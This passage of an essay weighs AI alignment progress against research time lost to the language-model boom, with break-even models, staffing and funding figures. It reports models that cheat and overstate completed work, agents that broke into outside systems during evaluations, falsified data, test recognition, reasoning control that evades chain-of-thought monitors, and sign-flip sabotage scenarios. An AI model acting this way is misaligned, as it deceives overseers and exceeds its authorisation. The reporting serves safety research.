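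People who gave the same models difficult work sometimes formed a much worse impression. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on one researcher's experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, describes models that stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what they had left out. On very hard tasks they often cheated without making this clear. A separate copy of the model could catch some of the problems, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled it too. A commenter in another discussion cited Anthropic's report on Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when told to report such tasks.

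Redwood Research attributes the behaviour mainly to RL that rewards hard-to-check work for looking successful. The behaviour does not contradict the audits, because a model may refuse to blackmail anyone and still exaggerate how much of a research project it has completed. The researcher doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging work or have coherent goals of their own, and admits that unusually long and difficult tasks make the faults more common.

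Customers dislike these faults, so companies have good reason to fix them. The researcher gives a 70% chance that they will be much less common within a year on comparable work, and a 45% chance that they will be virtually gone. But similar problems will very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to judge, which includes much alignment research, and commercial incentives may not be enough to fix them there.

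This matters because Leike hopes that models will do much of the remaining research. During 2025, Claude took over nearly all the programming for Anthropic's alignment team, ran standard experiments, and did most of the reading of other models' transcripts. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep these tools. So the training that customers pay for has also sped up alignment research.

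A reader of Leike's post objected that copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. If five reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only about 0.03% of errors get past all five, but if they always overlook the same errors, 20% still get through. Leike suggests repeating important results many times, which helps more with random mistakes than with shared ones.

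### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

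Human mistakes contributed to these incidents, since the agents should not have been able to reach outside systems. The tests also required hacking, so they are weaker evidence of how agents behave in an office. But the agents' interest in the scoring system is close to what critics of outcome rewards feared. The agents went beyond their authorised task to succeed, even though they had presumably learned from imitation what permission means.

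OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, exceeded its limits less often in OpenAI's own tests. But when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment with apparent internet access, it sometimes attacked outside software projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

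The difference fits an argument by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, that models mostly misbehave when they misjudge what people want. He points to an earlier experiment in which a simulated trading agent broke the law under pressure, but almost never did when its instructions strongly discouraged it. Clear rules evidently help, but Astra often considered the limits of its task in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway, and users can't list every prohibited action in advance.

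UK AISI doesn't yet know how much Astra's behaviour depended on suspecting that it was in a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised that it is in one, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting without permission.

### Better behaved but harder to monitor

Investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack partly by reading the agents' chains of thought. Readable reasoning is one of the advantages on 307th's list, and the agents' reasoning was still readable enough after RL to be useful in a real emergency.

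Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain why a model's reasoning is often readable. A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once, so an intermediate result can return to the early layers only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Long reasoning therefore has to appear in the chain of thought. Pretraining gives the model a strong tendency to use words as people do, which makes this text understandable.

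Outcome-based RL can even make the chain of thought more revealing. If developers reward only the final answer, training doesn't favor reasoning that looks innocent, and models that exploit a faulty test often write in the chain of thought that they are doing so. But the same training does little to keep the reasoning readable, and small experiments had already shown language models drifting away from ordinary English under outcome rewards. Developers can also reduce readability by rewarding short or harmless-looking reasoning, or by choosing a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without words.

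OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Both claims rest on several kinds of test, some run by outside groups.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Followed unauthorised instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
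| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Mentioned a possible test while doing the coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Obeyed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The flags in the first row are the weakest evidence of improvement, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and a model that reveals less there may receive fewer flags without behaving better. The message-board and falsified-data results don't have this problem, since those tests checked what the models did. But Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research, which ran the falsified-data test, found signs of such recognition in 41–51% of Astra's runs across its tests, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

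The last row measures how well a model can control its reasoning in chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens. For example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. Such control could help a model hide its intentions. Astra could also do badly on a test without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to, even with another model monitoring it for this.

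Astra still couldn't disguise complicated reasoning as unrelated text, so if a harmful plan needs long reasoning, a monitor has a good chance of seeing some of it. But Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could. UK AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may take a person about ten times as long. Most of the decline in readability came from short or empty chains of thought, and much of the gap disappeared when Astra wrote more.

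OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning grew more during RL training than earlier models' control did. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular kinds of reasoning in any significant way. It is also confident that changes to the model's design did not cause the increase. The timing makes RL a plausible cause, but more capable models may also gain such control for other reasons.

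Some outsiders suspected that Astra's design had contributed to the decline. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that part of Astra runs its calculations through the same group of layers several times before writing anything. Studies have found that this method can match ordinary transformers with 50–90% less computing. Businesses were complaining about the price of the best models, so the savings had commercial appeal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the method to keep Astra's reasoning legible. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions OpenAI's claim that the method had little to do with the decline.

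Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies imitating it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, warned that others might take the method further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommended that developers consider readability before adopting a new design. OpenAI has since said it will not let readability decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned.

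### What good behaviour says about later models

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. Like 307th, he believes that pretraining gives models an understanding of human values and that progress will stay gradual. He thinks developers can therefore learn from their mistakes and try again, and that each well-behaved model could help supervise a slightly more capable successor.

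Hubinger agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but thinks they have not yet faced the hardest tests. People can still read what models produce and recognise when it is wrong. The bad behaviour researchers have found, such as blackmail, has also been easy to identify. A more capable model might hide its faults better, so success in correcting obvious faults is weak evidence that developers could correct subtle ones.

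In early 2024 he estimated the chance of catastrophe from three causes: pretraining alone producing a model with bad aims (5–10%), RL bringing out a bad character that the model had learned from human writing (10–15%), and RL on long tasks creating an agent with its own long-term goals (20–25%). By late 2025 he had lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%, because larger models trained only to predict text had continued to act as predictors. This was his most optimistic revision, and his greatest worry is the RL that developers have added to pretraining.

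Garriga-Alonso doubts that this added training will overcome what models learned from people. He accepts that long tasks will make agents pursue goals more consistently, but he expects them to keep accepting correction if developers teach this early. He also thinks developers would catch a dangerous change in time by using earlier models, written reasoning and measurements of a network's internal activity.

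Hubinger answered that a misaligned model could be dangerous without taking over the world itself, because companies will probably use it to design its successor, and it could make that successor share its aims. Another participant argued that having to write down its plans would greatly limit what such a model could sabotage. Hubinger was less reassured because some sabotage takes very little reasoning. For example, a model could reverse a plus or minus sign in an experiment and make a good safety method look useless. Hubinger's objection is stronger than it was in 2025 because Astra is better at working without written reasoning, although nobody has shown that Astra would attempt such sabotage unprompted.

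The evidence so far therefore concerns RL on tasks that mostly last minutes or hours. Hubinger thought in 2025 that developers had done little training on long-term goals in the real world, so we can't tell from either good audit results or the July break-ins what such training would do. He proposes deliberately creating small models with this fault, so researchers can learn to detect and correct it before it appears in a product. The market for longer tasks is growing. In late September 2026, OpenAI added a section to Astra's safety report about "dots", always-on agents built on the model. Customers who use such agents give developers a reason to train for work that lasts weeks.

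## How to weigh lost time against easier alignment

Language models may have spared alignment researchers some of the work they once expected to do, but the money these models attracted has left less time for the rest. A simple model can compare the two effects, though only as an illustration, because several of its inputs are guesses.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose alignment researchers start by doing 1 unit of work a year, and their effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.22 a year, or about 25% a year. In T years they complete (e^(0.22T) − 1)/0.22 units. If AGI arrives after eight years, they will have completed 21.9 units.

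Without the commercial success of language models, AGI might have arrived later. Two more weeks would have brought the field's total work to 22.1 units (1.01 times the original), four more months to 23.9 (1.09 times), and five more years to 74.8 (3.4 times). Five years add so much because the field keeps growing. By the end of the thirteenth year it does more than 17 units of work a year, compared with fewer than 6 at the end of the eighth.

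To break even, the imitation paradigm has to reduce the work that alignment requires by the same factor as the time available shrinks. It would have to remove about 1% of the work to make up for losing two weeks, 8% for four months and 71% for five years. In the five-year case, if aligning agents trained from scratch in games took 70 units of work, aligning language models would have to take about 20.

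The three periods roughly match earlier guesses. Two weeks is within Christiano's range for ChatGPT's launch, and four months is near the top of Habryka's. Five years is the middle of one commenter's range for OpenAI's early bets on language models, if those bets brought AGI forward by as much as they did chatbots.

The eight years of preparation are also a guess, but a longer period changes the result little. With 20 years of preparation, five more years multiply the work by 3.0 instead of 3.4. With three years of preparation, the factor rises to 5.1.

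The start of preparation time matters much more. If the first systems worth studying had also appeared five years later, researchers would have had eight years on either path, and the factor would return to 1. Any reduction in the work would then be a net gain. If those systems had appeared only two years later, researchers would have had 11 years instead of 8, and the factor would be 2.1. Both results assume the field would have been no larger at the later start, although it could have spent the extra years recruiting.

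### Serial work, funding and competition

The table gives the break-even factor under other assumptions. A value below 1 means the faster path is better even if language models are no easier to align.

| Assumption | Two weeks lost | Four months lost | Five years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1.01 | 1.09 | 3.4 |
| Research speed rises with staff to the power 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| Extra staff make no difference | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.6 |
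| The boom gives the field 50% more staff | 0.67 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| Competition wastes a quarter of the work | 1.35 | 1.46 | 4.6 |

The factor is lower if research is serial, which may seem to contradict Soares's warning about steps that nobody can hurry. In the basic case, the lost years are valuable because the field would have been large by then. If extra staff make no difference, a late year adds no more progress than an early one, so 13 years allow only 1.6 times as much progress as 8. But language models then help only if they shorten the longest chain of steps, and removing nine tenths of the other work would make no difference.

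The boom could also make up for some of the lost time. Giving the field 50% more staff throughout the eight years would more than make up for four lost months, but not for five lost years. The boom might instead raise the field's growth rate. Raising annual growth from 22% to 25% would be enough to make up for four lost months, but making up for five lost years would require raising it to 25% from less than 8%.

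Competition can waste alignment work. Managers may ignore the result of a safety test, or a cheaper model design may make a monitoring method useless. If the field loses a quarter of its work this way, alignment must require a quarter less work under the imitation paradigm to compensate, even if AGI comes no sooner. Compared with a loss of this size, it hardly matters whether ChatGPT's launch brought AGI forward by two weeks or four months.

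### How fast the field has grown

The safety field's growth rate is the best-measured input to this comparison. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 on other safety work, such as policy, up from 100. On these figures, the technical field grew 26% a year.

McAleese's fitted curve gives slower growth for the technical field, 21% a year. He estimated how many people each organisation employs now and assumed it had always been that size. The curve therefore includes new organisations but misses the growth of existing ones, so it overstates the field's early size. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 said it had at most 30 researchers, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years would be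 35% a year. For growth rates between 21% and 35%, the break-even factor for five lost years ranges from 3.0 to 4.8.

Another commenter suspected that McAleese was still missing many people, since each of his revisions had raised the figures for past years. The true number might be 50–100% higher. The undercount would not affect the break-even factor if he missed the same share every year, because the factor depends only on growth.

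Technical safety staffing began to rise quickly around 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and its growth from 2010 to 2025 fits a single exponential curve fairly well. Policy and other non-technical work began growing faster around 2023, which fits the view that chatbots alarmed the public. The boom therefore probably enlarged the policy field more than the technical one. Without the boom, technical safety research would probably still have grown by at least 8% a year.

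Capability research seems to have grown faster still. One reader of McAleese's post pointed out that OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and guessed that the capabilities field was growing by 30–40% a year. If capability research grows by 35% a year and technical safety by 21%, the ratio of safety to capability researchers halves in a little over six years. This supports the critics' claim that most of the new resources go to capability, although many of OpenAI's new employees presumably work in sales and other non-research jobs.

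### Where the money for safety comes from

Safety funding has recently risen faster than staffing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. For 2026, the four largest technology firms planned capital spending of almost 400 times that year's safety total.

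The totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and two funders have no entry for 2025. Many figures are best guesses that can change quickly. The estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, fell from $350 million in a summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* to $200 million in November. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Manifund lists only about $530 million in 2026 grants from Coefficient Giving, some of it spread over two years.

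The increase also came late. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, organised $33 million of grants in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Its total rose to $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz became a second donor. Like private investment in AI, the fund's giving did not jump in the year after ChatGPT's launch.

The OpenAI Foundation is the only large entry in the bulletin that clearly depends on the success of chatbots. The Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026, about a seventh of the total. It said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants, but it had not published a list by November. Its programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people, so alignment will receive only part of the money. The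 Astralis Foundation, which hopes to reach about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Chatbot sales could contribute more through AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which the bulletin does not cover.

Tripling the field's funding does not triple its research. According to an April 2026 review of hiring in the field, training programmes would produce 2,000–2,500 fellows that year, about twice the number of people McAleese had counted in the whole field. But organisations lacked experienced researchers to supervise them, and only a few dozen people worldwide were deciding on grants. The new money may therefore take years to increase the amount of useful work, and the boom leaves the field less time for that to happen.

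### How much work is left

In 2026, an alignment researcher tried to estimate how far the field had come, using a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme and a famous unsolved problem in mathematics to impossible. Rough estimates from Claude and ChatGPT put the work of making steam engines safe at 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo at 3.3–3.7 million. Alignment had so far taken an estimated 3,600–27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000.

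He judged that the field was about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI might soon do under supervision. If 10,000 person-years are 10% of the work, the whole job takes 100,000. This is several times the effort spent on steam engines and far less than that spent on Apollo, and he thought alignment belonged between the two. All of these figures are rough. The two chatbots' estimates of past work barely overlapped, and he called the 10% a gut feeling.

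Still, they show how much extra time might help. If the field is 10% done and keeps growing by 20% a year, it will be 43% done after eight years and finished after 13. Four months more than eight years would raise that 43% only to 46%. If the field is 20% done now, it will be 86% done after eight years and need only ten more months to finish. A few extra months are therefore unlikely to matter, but they could matter a great deal if AGI arrives just before the work is complete.

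The researcher hoped for at least another five years before AGI, by which time the field would be 25% or 50% done. He calculated that even if annual growth rose to 50% immediately, the field would reach only about 40% or 80% in those five years. He did not want to leave the rest of the work to imperfectly aligned AI systems, and compared doing so to asking what might be a fox to design a hen-house.

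Counting person-years makes sense only if ordinary research adds up to a solution. If alignment depends on a discovery that hardly anyone is working towards, most of the 10,000 person-years may contribute nothing. He doubted that it does, because safety engineers in other fields mostly succeed by adding one precaution after another, but he could not rule it out.

He was less exact about how much work language models had saved. Earlier researchers had worried, for example, that an AI might divide up the world so differently from people that nobody could explain to it what a diamond or a box was. A language model can reply to a request for a diamond with a question about what kind the user wants. This made work on that problem largely unnecessary, at least if advanced AI still contains or can consult a language model. But he did not say how many person-years it saved, which is necessary for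 calculating the break-even point.

### From effort to risk

We can also compare the two sides by estimating how much each changes the chance of a catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35% in a podcast by the group. Transformer reports that he thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He considers risk "very elastic to how much people try".

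Suppose that ten times as much effort would lower the risk from 35% to 7%, and that each further tenfold increase would again divide it by five. Risk is then proportional to effort to the power −0.7. The extra work from five more years would lower the risk from 35% to 15%, while four more months would lower it to 33% and two more weeks by about a quarter of a percentage point. If reaching 7% took a hundred times as much effort, five more years would lower the risk only to 23%. Even that may overstate the benefit of more research time, because Greenblatt's 7% also assumes coordination between countries, which researchers cannot achieve by working longer.

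In the calculation above, five more years cut the risk by a little more than half. Some people think the good news about language models has reduced it by at least as much. The researcher who made the steam-engine comparison had at least halved his estimate of the chance of catastrophe over about five years, mainly because of the nature of language models and progress in aligning them. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

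Taken literally, this comparison gives too much weight to the luck. Neither person separated the effect of the imitation paradigm from that of several years of research. People also change their minds about risk for reasons unrelated to any change in the risk itself. But if the revisions are even roughly right, the advantage is comparable to the loss of years.

The value of effort is disputed. In a forum discussion, one participant guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, could lower the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another thought a 90% reduction could not be right, because the different methods would tend to fail together. The first participant also said that simply spending a billion dollars on such research today would not work. Like Christiano, this participant expected safety work to become more productive once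 researchers have powerful AI to study. If so, the basic model gives early years too much weight.

### Stakes that rise with ability

The model also treats the amount of work required as fixed. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt this in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks AI models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If an AI model's rate of serious errors falls to a fifth while people give it ten times as many important tasks, the number of serious errors doubles. Commercial success increases the number of tasks, so it can raise the standard that alignment has to meet even if it doesn't bring AGI sooner.

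Barak's graphs are sketches of his intuitions and contain no data. His most hopeful point is that alignment kept improving after models became too capable for people to supervise reliably. Because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, developers can use them to monitor one another. If this changed, he warns, even measuring alignment would become hard.

He thinks AI is not yet aligned well enough to take over the remaining research, which he expects to need many rounds of experiments. Developers cannot wait for AI to do this work, he says, because they will meanwhile be using AI for increasingly important tasks. The experiments will take time, so his view gives some support to people who worry about a shorter timeline.

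Barak considers society's lack of preparation the worst news of all and perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he thinks a pause is impractical and is not confident that governments would use the time wisely. The break-even model, by contrast, assumes that researchers put every added week to use, which is plausible for a team with experiments waiting to run but optimistic for a legislature.

### The input that decides the result

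Researchers have measured only one of these inputs, the growth in staff, and only roughly. Funding totals mix records with estimates. The date of AGI, the time lost, the share of work that competition wastes and the work that language models saved are all guesses.

The uncertainty about time hardly matters for ChatGPT's launch. Anyone who accepts even a few of the advantages on 307th's list will probably agree that language models removed 8% of the work. But the models existed before the launch, so those advantages can't offset the time it lost. Only the safety work that the launch prompted can make up for the lost weeks. A small increase in funding or staff would be enough, unless competition wasted more than the increase added.

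Whether the commercial success of language models as a whole made up for the lost time depends most on when useful alignment research would otherwise have begun. If researchers could have learned nearly as much from AlphaZero and image classifiers, language models would need to have removed 71% of the work to make up for five lost years. Removing any of the work would be enough if there was little worth studying before language models and they too would have arrived five years later without that success.
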